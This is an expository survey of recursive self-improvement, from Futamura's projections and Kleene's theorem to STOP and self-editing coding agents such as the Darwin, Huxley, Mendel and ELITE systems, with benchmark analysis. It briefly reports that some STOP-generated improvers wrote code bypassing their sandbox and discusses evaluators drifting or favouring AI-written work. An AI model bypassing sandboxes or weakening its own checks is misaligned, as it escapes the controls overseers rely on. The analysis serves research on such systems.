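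A program can use each new version to make the next and still be a case of weak self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's example, an optimiser makes its own code perhaps 20% faster on the first application and 3% faster on the second (the figures are illustrative), and soon can't improve it further. If the optimiser preserves the behaviour of every program it works on, *I*₁ gives the same outputs as *I*₀, only sooner. *I*₁(*I*₁) is then the same program as *I*₀(*I*₁), so the gains shrink just as they would if the old optimiser were run repeatedly. The exception is an optimiser that searches until a time limit, because a faster version gets further before it has to stop.

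### Futamura's projections

Computer scientists understand self-application best for specialisers. A specialiser takes a program *p* with two inputs, together with a value *a* for the first, and returns a program that needs only the second:

*spec(p, a)(b) = p(a, b)*

For example, a program that raises *x* to the power *n* may use a loop that runs *n* times. If *n* is always 3, a specialiser can replace the loop with *x*·*x*·*x*. A specialiser is thus an improver whose goal is speed when one input is known in advance.

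In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura considered what happens when *p* is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs by reading them one instruction at a time. In a tiny language where D means "double the number" and A means "add 1", the program DDA turns 5 into 21. To run it, the interpreter looks up what each letter means and carries out that instruction. The meaning of the letters doesn't depend on the number, so a specialiser can do all the looking up in advance. It returns DDA in compiled form, a program with three instructions that double the number twice and add 1.

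A specialiser has two inputs of its own, a program and a value, so it can also specialise itself. The three results are known as Futamura's projections:

| Formula | Result | What the result does |
|---|---|---|
| *spec(int, source)* | a compiled program | does the same as the source program, without the interpreter |
| *spec(spec, int)* | a compiler | turns any source program into a compiled one |
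| *spec(spec, spec)* | a compiler generator | turns any interpreter into a compiler |

Here *int* is the interpreter. The compiler in the second row takes DDA and returns the same result as *spec(int, DDA)*. It can be faster than the specialiser because it contains the results of analysing the interpreter. The compiler generator saves time in the same way when somebody needs compilers for many languages.

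Another round of self-application adds nothing, because running the compiler generator on the specialiser produces the same compiler generator. Let *cogen* = *spec(spec, spec)* be the compiler generator. By the definition of *spec*, *cogen(p)* = *spec(spec, p)* for every program *p*, so *cogen(spec)* = *spec(spec, spec)* = *cogen*.

The compiled programs don't improve either, since all three routes produce the same compiled code. The equations don't even guarantee that self-application saves time. A trivial specialiser that just stores the value *a* next to the program *p* satisfies all of them, but its "compiler" returns the interpreter packaged with the source program, which runs no faster than before. In the mid-1980s, Neil Jones and colleagues in Copenhagen built the first specialiser that produced useful compilers by self-application.

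### How a program gets its own code

The specialiser in these examples receives its own code from outside. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can also reconstruct its code without help. His second recursion theorem states that for every computable function *Q* of two inputs, there is a program *p* such that, for every *y*,

*p(y) = Q(p, y)*

A programmer can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own finished text. The lazy specialiser is enough for the proof.

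1. Let *D* be a program that takes a text *d* and an input *y*, constructs the text *spec(d, d)*, and returns *Q(spec(d, d), y)*.
2. Let *p* be *spec(D, D)*, which is *D* with its own text stored as the first input.
3. Given *y*, *p* does what *D* does with the inputs *D* and *y*. It returns *Q(spec(D, D), y)*, and since *spec(D, D)* is *p*, this is *Q(p, y)*.

The program contains the text of *D* and a way to rebuild the whole program from that text. It doesn't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another complete copy, and so on.

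If *Q(p, y)* is *p*, the program prints its own text and is called a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. If *Q(p, y)* is *I(p)* for some improver *I*, the program prints an improved version of itself. Practical systems seldom need the theorem, because a program can usually read its own source file or get the text from the code that starts it.

### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues base a theory of self-improvement on Kleene's theorem. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own code and use the results to change it. Their program combines a simulator that runs a program for at most *T* steps, an evaluator that judges the run, and a modifier that returns a new text. If *f*(*x*) is the text that these three make from *x*, the central equation of the paper is

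*φ_ω ≃ φ_f(ω)*

They obtain the program *ω* from Rogers's theorem, the form of the recursion theorem described earlier. The equation means only that *ω* behaves like its modified version, which doesn't require *ω* to read its own code or return new code. But they take it to mean that *ω* simulates, evaluates and modifies its own code.

For example, suppose *f* adds a line to a program that adds 1 to its answer. The equation then requires *ω* to give the same answer as *ω* plus 1, so *ω* can never give an answer at all. The program that Zhang and colleagues describe in words satisfies a different equation, for every input *y*:

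*φ_ω(y) = f(ω)*

This is Kleene's theorem with *Q(p, y)* = *f(p)*. In the example, the program prints its own text with the extra line added.

The appendix has the right definition. It requires a program to contain a description from which it can rebuild its whole text, and to output *f* of that text as its successor. However, the appendix also repeats the original equation, and it supports the claim that *ω* meets the definition only by referring back to the main text. The equation doesn't describe the program that Zhang and colleagues want, but the mistake is easy to repair because the proof above shows that such a program exists.

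Zhang and colleagues' other results establish less than they seem to. In one theorem, they claim that a self-modifying program of this kind can reach every possible program text in a finite number of steps. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all texts in order, so the program reaches bad texts as easily as good ones. The theorem also fails for some starting programs. In the appendix's definition, each program uses the modifier in its own code to take the next step, so a program whose modifier changes nothing never changes. They also prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, but only after replacing its evaluator with a proof checker and its modifier with a proof searcher like Schmidhuber's.

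They also do not claim that any existing language model has crossed the threshold. They find that models have only partial and unreliable knowledge of their own workings. Their proof that a self-description is necessary covers only systems that receive none of their own code from outside. It does not cover the best-known early experiment with a language model, in which the system was given at least some of its own code.

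### STOP

In STOP, an ordinary loop hands the improver its own code. The seed improver *I*₀ is the simple one described earlier, which returns the highest-scoring of several versions that the language model *L* proposes. Its request tells the model to be creative and to make a change that is new and not trivial. Each later improver comes from the one before it:

*Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)*

The current improver appears twice in this formula because it is both the program making the improvement and the program being improved. The utility is now the meta-utility *û*. A round proceeds as follows.

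1. *Iₜ₋₁* sends the language model its own code and a description of *û*, and asks for better versions.
2. It scores the candidates with *û*. To compute each score, STOP runs the candidate on every task in a fixed collection and averages the results.
3. *Iₜ₋₁* returns one of the candidates, which becomes *Iₜ*.

Scoring takes many calls to the language model because each candidate makes its own calls in step 2. In the main experiment, Zelikman and colleagues used about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 per round.

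The current improver chooses its successor by whatever rule its code contains. The loop never checks whether *Iₜ* scores higher than *Iₜ₋₁*, so the successor replaces the current improver even if it is worse.

GPT-4 proposed a wide range of strategies. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best versions and tries to improve each of them. Another was to improve a program one function at a time. GPT-4 also wrote many genetic algorithms, but most had no chance of working because they changed random characters or joined pieces of two programs together. After ten rounds, one improver kept the three best solutions and alternated between cautious and adventurous requests. The alternation appeared only in the seventh round, although changes generally became smaller over time. Later rounds mostly refined an existing idea, for instance by storing scores to avoid recomputing them.

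Zelikman and colleagues asked for thousands of improvements to a seed that ran its code in a sandbox (a restricted environment). Well under 1% of the replies contained code that bypassed the sandbox.

### The parity experiment

The main task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule selects some of the ten positions in a string of 0s and 1s, and the string's label is 1 if the selected positions contain an odd number of 1s. If the rule selects the first and third positions, for example, 1000000000 has the label 1 and 1010000000 has the label 0. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to predict the labels of 20 new ones.

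Guessing gets half the labels right. But ten positions allow only 1,024 possible rules, so a program can try them all and keep the one that matches the most labels. If 5% of the 100 labels are wrong, the correct rule should match about 95 of them, while a wrong rule matches about 50. This method should get almost every new label right, so a score of 60% or 65% looks rather poor.

The fixed collection consisted of five copies of this task, because an improver can return programs of different quality on different attempts. A program's score was its average accuracy on 20 instances, each with its own hidden rule. Zelikman and colleagues then tested the improvers on 50 new instances. They had also corrected the scoring fault that had produced accuracies of over 1,000%.

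With GPT-4, the average test score over five runs rose in the first three rounds, though individual runs could go down as well as up. The researchers give these scores for simpler improvers:

| Improver | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, without scoring | 57.7% (49.6% if attempts that end in an error count) |
| Seed improver | 61% |
| Greedy improver | 64.2% |

The greedy improver makes as many requests as it can, picks the best result and starts again from there until its budget runs out. It is a fixed improver applied repeatedly to the same task, so it can achieve some of what self-application might achieve without being applied to itself.

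### Other tasks

An improver that does well on parity may be useless for anything else. Lemma 1 does not guarantee otherwise, because it assumes tasks drawn independently from the whole range of interest, and the collection contained only one task. Zelikman and colleagues therefore took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks without further changes.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
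|---|---|---|---|
| Find a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assign facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfy a list of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Split a network to cut as many links as possible | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks, and the difference was very large on 3-SAT. The researchers had picked it for its results on parity with noise, so luck in that selection can't explain its scores on the other tasks. Of the five, only parity without noise is closely related to the original task. The researchers also did not show the language model the parity task while it was rewriting the improver.

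It is less clear why the improved version was better. Its code requests a batch of candidates at each of three temperatures, which control how much the model's replies vary, while the seed requests a single batch. The best of three batches will usually beat the best of one, even if the requests are no better. The greedy improver would have been a useful comparison here too, but the researchers report its score only for parity with noise. The code also calculates new temperatures from the scores, but they have no effect because the loop keeps using the original list. A high meta-utility alone wouldn't reveal that STOP had selected an improver with a part that did nothing.

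Zelikman and colleagues don't believe that STOP's improvers were better than any experts could write by hand. They also don't call STOP fully recursive self-improvement, because it changes only the code around the language model. Zhang and colleagues likewise count it as weak self-improvement in Yampolskiy's classification, although each improver makes the next.

### Results with weaker models

The GPT-4 version used here dates from March 2023. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, and the average score fell over successive rounds with both. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. These results are weak evidence of what newer models would do, but how the runs failed is informative.

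GPT-3.5's seed improver scored higher on parity than GPT-4's (65% against 61%), mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time, such as a neural network that trained for a thousand rounds. But GPT-3.5 was worse at rewriting the improver because, although its ideas were generally reasonable, its code was often wrong or too simple.

One of its strategies was to replace strings at random, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to a short parity program but ruined the improver's longer code. For example, if each line has a 2% chance of damage, a 10-line program has an 82% chance of staying intact, but a 60-line program has only a 30% chance.

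In other runs, most of the proposed changes were harmful, and the improver selected a version that returned its input unchanged. That version scored better than the harmful ones, but it could not improve any program, including itself. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly, partly because many of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

### Whether better improvers of tasks make better improvers

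STOP selects improvers by how well they improve programs for tasks such as parity, and then uses them to improve improvers. This makes sense only if improvers that are better at the first job also tend to be better at the second. Zelikman and colleagues call this an intuition, and they acknowledge that an improver can get better at tasks without getting better at optimising itself.

We can reasonably expect some connection, because an improver is also a program. Rewriting it is another programming task, and keeping several good candidates should help with almost any such task. The gains on 3-SAT and the other new tasks suggest that at least some of what STOP found was general.

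But the connection can fail, as GPT-3.5's random replacements show, because an improver is usually longer than the programs it improves and easier to break. It is also much harder to score. A parity program needs only a short test, while an improver has to make many requests to a language model before it gets a score, so a strategy that tests many candidates may be excellent for parity but impractical for improvers.

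In the extreme case, an improver could contain an excellent parity program and return it whatever program it was given to improve. It would score almost 100% on parity. Run on its own code, it would return the parity program, which isn't an improver, and the process would end. This is unlikely in STOP because the model isn't given the task, but the meta-utility would rank such an improver first. Yampolskiy reports a more general worry from the philosopher David Chalmers, called the correlation obstacle, that perhaps none of the abilities we want to increase correlates with the ability to design better software.

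A direct test would have improvers with different task scores each rewrite the same seed. If the premise is right, those with higher scores should generally produce better improvers. Another test would compare STOP with a version in which *I*₀ does all the rewriting, so that *I*₂ = *I*₀(*I*₁) instead of *I*₁(*I*₁). Zelikman and colleagues report neither test. The rise over the first three rounds is what we'd expect if better improvers rewrote the code better, but several rounds of rewriting could also have caused it, whichever improver did them.

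### A utility that counts later generations

The meta-utility could instead reward an improver for the quality of its successors. This is hard to define without going round in circles, because a successor's quality depends partly on its own successors. Zelikman and colleagues propose a solution in their appendix, though they didn't use it in the experiments. They state it for maximisers, which need no starting program. Let *ũ*(*M*) be the average score of the programs that the maximiser *M* produces for a set of tasks, and let *λ* be a number between 0 and 1. Then

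- with probability *λ*, *u^λ(M)* = *ũ(M)*
- otherwise, *u^λ(M)* = *u^λ(M(u^λ))*.

We can think of this as tossing a coin that lands heads with probability *λ*. If it lands heads, we score *M* on the tasks. If it lands tails, we use *M* to produce a better maximiser and toss again for that one. The definition refers to itself, but the tossing ends after 1/*λ* tosses on average. With *λ* = 0.5, *M*'s task score has a weight of 50%, its successor's score 25%, the next one's 12.5%, and so on.

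Suppose maximiser A is good at tasks but bad at producing maximisers, while B is slightly worse at tasks but produces excellent maximisers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all of a maximiser's successors have the same task score.

| Maximiser | Own task score | Successors' task score | Average *u^λ*, *λ* = 0.9 | Average *u^λ*, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
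| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.875 |

The ordinary task score *ũ* ranks A first, and so does *u^λ* if *λ* is above about 0.82. With a lower *λ*, later generations count for more and B ranks first. Scoring also takes more computation when *λ* is low, because each additional generation has to be produced before it can be scored.

The process might eventually arrive at a maximiser that returns its own text when asked to maximise *u^λ*. Zelikman and colleagues warn that it could just as well be a minimiser, so returning itself does not show that it is good at maximising. A program that always returns whatever scores lowest does as badly as possible on every task, and if its successors are copies of itself, they do too. Its own *u^λ* is therefore as low as it can be, so it returns itself when asked to optimise *u^λ*.

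The preference for high scores comes only from the seed improver's instruction to return the highest-scoring candidate, not from the equations. In STOP, that instruction is part of the code that the language model rewrites, and an improver that lost it could keep choosing worse and worse successors. An acceptance rule that the improver could not change, which kept the old version unless the new one scored higher on fresh tasks, would probably catch the mistake in the first round.

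## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In STOP, each improver chose its own successor. Coding agents that edit their own scaffolds usually leave this choice to a separate program that they can't edit. The language model stays fixed, so any improvement has to come from the code around it. Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. The outer program picks a parent from the versions made so far.
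2. The parent receives its own source code, usually with the record of a task it failed, and writes a changed copy.
3. The outer program checks that the copy still runs and can still edit code.
4. It runs the copy on benchmark tasks, and the results influence which parents it picks later.

The agent therefore both solves benchmark tasks and edits its own code. These tasks are more alike than writing a parity program and rewriting an improver, because both involve changing programs in a repository. The systems differ most in how the outer program picks the parent.

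### One line of descent or an archive

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes SICA, an agent that edits its entire codebase and follows a single line of descent. Its score on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Because later versions inherit early choices, a run that starts with poor ideas can end up far behind one that starts with good ones. The language model also had trouble thinking of changes that were both new and feasible.

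Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead kept an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The outer program picks parents from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few children. As a simplified example, suppose a version's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. A version that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 10, and a version that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of 30, so the lower-scoring version is three times as likely to be picked.

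An archive is useful when an improvement takes several edits. The list program described earlier needs two edits together. An archive can keep a version with only the first edit, and a later version may add the second.

The Darwin machine started from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Over 80 rounds, each producing one new version, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with Claude editing the agent and o3-mini solving the exercises. To save money, the researchers tested each new version on ten tasks first and tested only the promising ones on more. Additions to the agent included finer editing tools and better handling of long contexts.

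The Darwin machine also did better than a control that always built on the most recent version. The most recent version may be bad, so this control is weaker than a search like SICA's, which Zhang and colleagues class as hill-climbing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much an archive improves on keeping only the best version.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group that includes Schmidhuber, evaluates a potential parent by adding up the successes and failures of that version and all its descendants. It does so because a version's own success rate is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve, as Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*.

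| Version | Its own tasks | Its two children's tasks | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 37% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 and 8 of 10 | 67% |

A looks like the better parent by its own score, but B looks better by the pooled rate. The machine draws a random success rate for each version from the range that the results make plausible, and picks the version with the highest draw. A version with few results may be better than it looks, and its wide range means it is sometimes picked over a version with a higher pooled rate.

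After *N* task runs, the machine makes a new version only if the archive contains at most *N*^α versions, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Otherwise it tests an existing one. With α = 0.6, 200 task runs allow about 24 versions, and 800 allow about 55. At the end, the machine returns the version with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, such as the 5th percentile of the plausible range. A version that solved 45 of 50 tasks then ranks above one that solved 3 of 3, because their estimates are about 80% and 47%.

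According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a search with access to the true pooled rates could simulate the original Gödel machine. The Huxley machine itself has only estimates of those rates from a few hundred task runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the machine's reported result as 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

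*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but gives the parent more evidence. Instead of the record of one failed task, the parent may see its own records on two tasks, or its own record and another branch's agent's record on the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that guesses which part to fix is right 25% of the time. If the same fault also caused a failure on a task that uses only two of those parts, the editor's guess is right 50% of the time. Real records rarely narrow the choice so neatly. In the researchers' simulations, the advantage disappeared when they assumed that comparing records didn't help the editor find faults.

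They then ran both machines with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, allowing each 200 task runs and 24 new versions. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, both started at 68.3%, and the Huxley machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel machine 78.3%. On Polyglot, both started at 50.8%, and the Huxley machine reached 77.9% and the Mendel machine 93.2%. The SWE-bench searches took about 93 and 96 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

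### Evaluators that change during the search

The Red Queen machine can also replace part of its evaluator. In its coding experiments, one codebase contains a coder, which writes patches, and a reviewer, which judges whether they are acceptable. The benchmark's tests still score the coder, and the reviewer adds a score that uses fewer resources and doesn't require running the tests.

Changing the reviewer in the middle of a search makes old and new scores incomparable. If a lenient reviewer approved 80% of one coder's patches and a strict reviewer approves 50% of another's, we can't tell which coder is better. Iacob and colleagues handle this in four steps:

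1. They divide the search into epochs. During an epoch, the same reviewer grades every coder.
2. Meanwhile, new reviewers grade a fixed set of patches for which the correct verdicts are known.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it has the best cautious estimate on that set.
4. The search deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer and regrades saved patches when it needs them.

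The reviewer can therefore change while the set of known verdicts stays fixed. In some experiments, the researchers also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting work that the previous one had accepted. They added this reward after finding that a reviewer from a search with a fixed criterion accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The extra reward produced a reviewer that accepted both at similar rates but was less accurate overall. For patches, such a reward could encourage a new reviewer to reject correct work that the old one had accepted.

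With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, and a Huxley-style search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%. Both percentages are multiples of 1/28, so if there were 56 held-out tasks, for example, the lead would be only four tasks. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5, the coder scored 71.7%. The search with the fixed evaluator scored 69.9% and used at least 1.35 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

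### Merging changes after reading the code

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, asked whether an agent could improve itself without running any benchmark tasks during the search. Their system, ELITE, uses the language model's judgement of the code instead. Each generation has five steps:

1. The model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
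2. The agent implements each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Scripts check that each resulting version compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files.
4. The agent reads about the versions that pass, chooses changes that work well together, and writes them into a single new version of the parent.
5. More scripts run this version through a few prepared scenarios to check, for example, that it answers tool calls in the right order and stops within a set limit. If it passes, it replaces the parent.

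In one generation, a version reported whether a shell command failed, but it timed out when a command printed 100,000 lines. Another version could read all 100,000 lines but did not report failures. The merged version did both. In another generation, a version let the editing tool accept text that only roughly matched the file. When asked to replace `timeout_s`, which was not in the file, the tool replaced `timeout_ms` instead. The merged version ignored differences in trailing spaces but rejected mismatches like this one.

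Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten generations with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also ran the Darwin and Huxley machines from the same starting agent, which solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| | Darwin | Huxley | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, average of three searches | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| Task runs during a search | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Tokens used | 2.9 billion | 2.1 billion | 80 million |
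| Time | 43 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Cost | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The times depend partly on how many processes each system ran at once, so the costs are more informative. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE rose from 33.3% to 45.6%, while single runs of the Darwin and Huxley machines reached 50.0% and 48.3%.

ELITE depends on the checks in steps 3 and 5, even though they don't measure how well an agent solves tasks. When the researchers removed them, the average score on the 60 tasks was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's. On two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the scores fell from 64.0% at the start to 51.3% and 45.3%. Without the checks, a broken agent can become the parent of the next generation and may be unable to repair itself. These figures are averages over three searches. Two normal searches and one whose final agent solved almost nothing would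 give about the same averages, so the checks may help mainly by preventing rare failures of this kind.

Ouroboros, the agent that Razzhigaev and colleagues built, also accepts changes to its code after language-model reviewers examine and approve them. The new code then handles the agent's later work. By August 2026, one copy had been talking to users for 161 days, at a cost of about $110,600 in model use. Users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and added a check that blocks exact duplicates. A coding benchmark would probably not have revealed that fault, and a reviewer can see what the new check does without running hundreds of tasks.

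### Whether 60 tasks can separate the results

With 60 tasks, each task counts for 1.7 percentage points. The table shows the number of tasks solved after each of Ren and colleagues' searches with DeepSeek.

| System | First search | Second search | Third search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51.3 |
| Darwin | 52 | 51 | 53 | 52.0 |
| Huxley | 52 | 53 | 54 | 53.0 |

The averages are all within two tasks of each other. A score of about 87% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so another sample of tasks could easily put the systems in a different order. By the formula used earlier, reliably detecting the difference between 85.6% and 88.3% would take about 2,300 tasks per agent, about three times as many as SWE-bench Pro's public set contains. Comparing results task by task would reduce the number needed, but 60 would still be far too few.

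The comparison also favours the Darwin and Huxley machines, because they used these 60 tasks to choose between versions. Their scores therefore include some luck, since a version could be chosen partly because it happened to do well on these tasks. ELITE didn't use the results, so its score doesn't have this bias. The figures are good evidence that ELITE came close to the other systems on these tasks, but they don't establish which of the three is best.

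The improvement over the starting agent, which solved 36 tasks, is much clearer. ELITE solved about 15 more, a difference of more than three standard errors even if we ignore that both agents ran on the same tasks.

### Whether the agents got better at their tasks

The papers on the other systems also report large gains, but with different models and tasks, so this table can't be used to rank the systems.

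| System | Model | Tasks | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | not compared here | sample of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, in stages | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |
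| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| ELITE | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Most of these gains are too large to be noise, though the Mendel machine's ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is less certain because it amounts to six tasks. Part of each gain may come from extra computation on each task rather than from better code. For example, one version in an ELITE search added a second pass in which the model reviewed the finished patch. On one task, this pass removed three stray database files containing 15,710 lines of text. This was useful, but a user could also have asked the original agent to check its work.

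*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to separate gains due to better code from gains due to extra computation. The method gives the starting scaffold as much computation as the evolved one uses, then measures both. Suppose the starting scaffold scores 50%, or 62% with the extra computation, and the evolved scaffold scores 70%. Then 12 of the 20 points come from computation and 8 from better code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) similarly compares evolving a scaffold with spending the same budget on repeated attempts or revisions.

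Iacob and colleagues' results give some idea of how large this effect can be. They tested GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The first row shows results with mini-SWE-agent, a simple human-written scaffold.

| Scaffold | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
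| Huxley-style search, fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Red Queen | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the Red Queen scaffold beats mini-SWE-agent by 13.3 points. Raising mini-SWE-agent's effort from low to high gains 14.2 points without any self-improvement. At high effort, the Red Queen's lead shrinks to 2.7 points, and the scaffold from the fixed-evaluator search scores slightly below mini-SWE-agent. Letting the model think longer can therefore achieve much of what these searches found at low effort. The evolved scaffold may still cost less, depending on how many tokens each approach uses per task.

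SICA is a partial exception, because its average time per problem fell slightly as its score rose. According to *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. These gains are real, but they also suggest that the first version wasted a lot of effort.

### How much a weak starting agent explains

The starting agents of the Darwin machine and ELITE had problems that almost any programmer would fix first. Both could change a file only by writing out the whole file again. ELITE's viewing tool also showed only the first 10,000 characters of a file, and many source files in large projects are longer than that.

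Ren and colleagues traced one ELITE search in which the score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. The first accepted version scored 81.7%, so a single update produced about four fifths of the gain. Four later updates added five points in total, although two of them lowered the score. Before the first merge, six of the seven changes had scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, and the seventh had scored 3.3%. At that stage, most reasonable edits raised the score substantially, whether or not ELITE merged them.

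The researchers also started ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Six accepted updates raised the score on the same 60 tasks from 71.7% to 83.3%. This gain is less than half the gain from the weaker agent, although the change of model may explain part of the difference. It also amounts to seven tasks and comes from a single search. The result is still useful because people already used the starting agent.

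In the paired test described earlier, Ouroboros scored about the same as OpenAI's Codex when both used the same model. Ouroboros had rewritten much of its own code, and Codex is among the best scaffolds that people have written. So the evidence that agents can repair a poor scaffold is much stronger than the evidence that they can improve on a very good one.

### Whether the gains transfer

If a search has found better ways of working, its scaffold should also help on tasks the search never used. Ren and colleagues tested this by running the scaffolds from the DeepSeek searches, without further changes, on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks.

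| Scaffold | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley scaffolds gained over 26 points on the tasks used in the search and almost nothing elsewhere. All three ELITE searches produced scaffolds that beat every Darwin and Huxley scaffold on both new benchmarks, so the difference is unlikely to come from one lucky search. However, all the SWE-bench Verified tasks came from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so ELITE's advantage may not hold for other projects.

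Overfitting probably explains part of the pattern, because only the Darwin and Huxley machines used the scores to choose versions. In a single search, Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to choose the best of the seven versions by their scores on 30 of the tasks. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than normal ELITE on the other two benchmarks. But overfitting can't explain the whole pattern, because normal ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without access to any scores. The starting agent's limitations may have done more harm on SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks often require changes to large projects.

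Liu and colleagues found that the Mendel machine's scaffold transferred better. They tested scaffolds from the Polyglot searches on SWE-bench Pro, where the starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley scaffold 13.3% and the Mendel scaffold 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in several programming languages, the starting agent scored 41.7%, the Huxley scaffold 43.3% and the Mendel scaffold 55.0%.

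Scaffolds can also transfer to other language models. Liu and colleagues replaced Qwen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 45.0% on the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the starting scaffold, 70.0% with the Huxley scaffold and 75.0% with the Mendel scaffold. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 50.0% with the starting scaffold, higher than V4-Pro, which suggests that this scaffold suited V4-Pro poorly. Part of V4-Pro's large gain may therefore come from removing an obstacle that affected it in particular. Ren and colleagues also swapped their two models. Qwen did better with the scaffold that ELITE had developed with DeepSeek than with the other transferred scaffolds on all three benchmarks.

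### Whether the agents got better at improving agents

Like STOP, the Darwin machine relies on the assumption that better task solvers are also better improvers. Zelikman and colleagues did not report a control in which the original improver did all the rewriting.

Zhang and colleagues ran such a control for the Darwin machine, in which the archive grew as usual but the original agent made every new version. The full Darwin machine did better, which is evidence that its later versions were better at editing than the original. The improvement may have been narrow, though. An agent that must rewrite whole files will often damage them, so a better file-editing tool would help with every later edit, but this source of improvement runs out once the agent has a good tool.

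The Huxley machine's pooled success rate reflects both how well a version solves tasks and how well it improves agents. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a version that solves tasks well will tend to have successful descendants even if it is no better at editing. Separating the two abilities would require having each version edit the same agent.

The Mendel machine's ablations (tests with one part removed) change the evidence an editor sees, not which agent does the editing. Without comparisons between two tasks, the score on Polyglot was 79.7%, and without comparisons between two branches it was 74.6%. The Huxley machine, which uses neither kind of comparison, scored 77.9%. Removing only the branch comparisons therefore did more harm than removing both kinds, but the difference is only two tasks and is probably noise. ELITE's ablations likewise change how the system proposes,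 merges or checks edits, and each accepted version still makes the next.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In the Darwin machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns records of failures into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent has no such procedure and is a single program containing a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which edits both agents. The researchers let hyperagents develop on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots. They then moved the hyperagents to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and measured how well the task agents that the hyperagents produced there performed.

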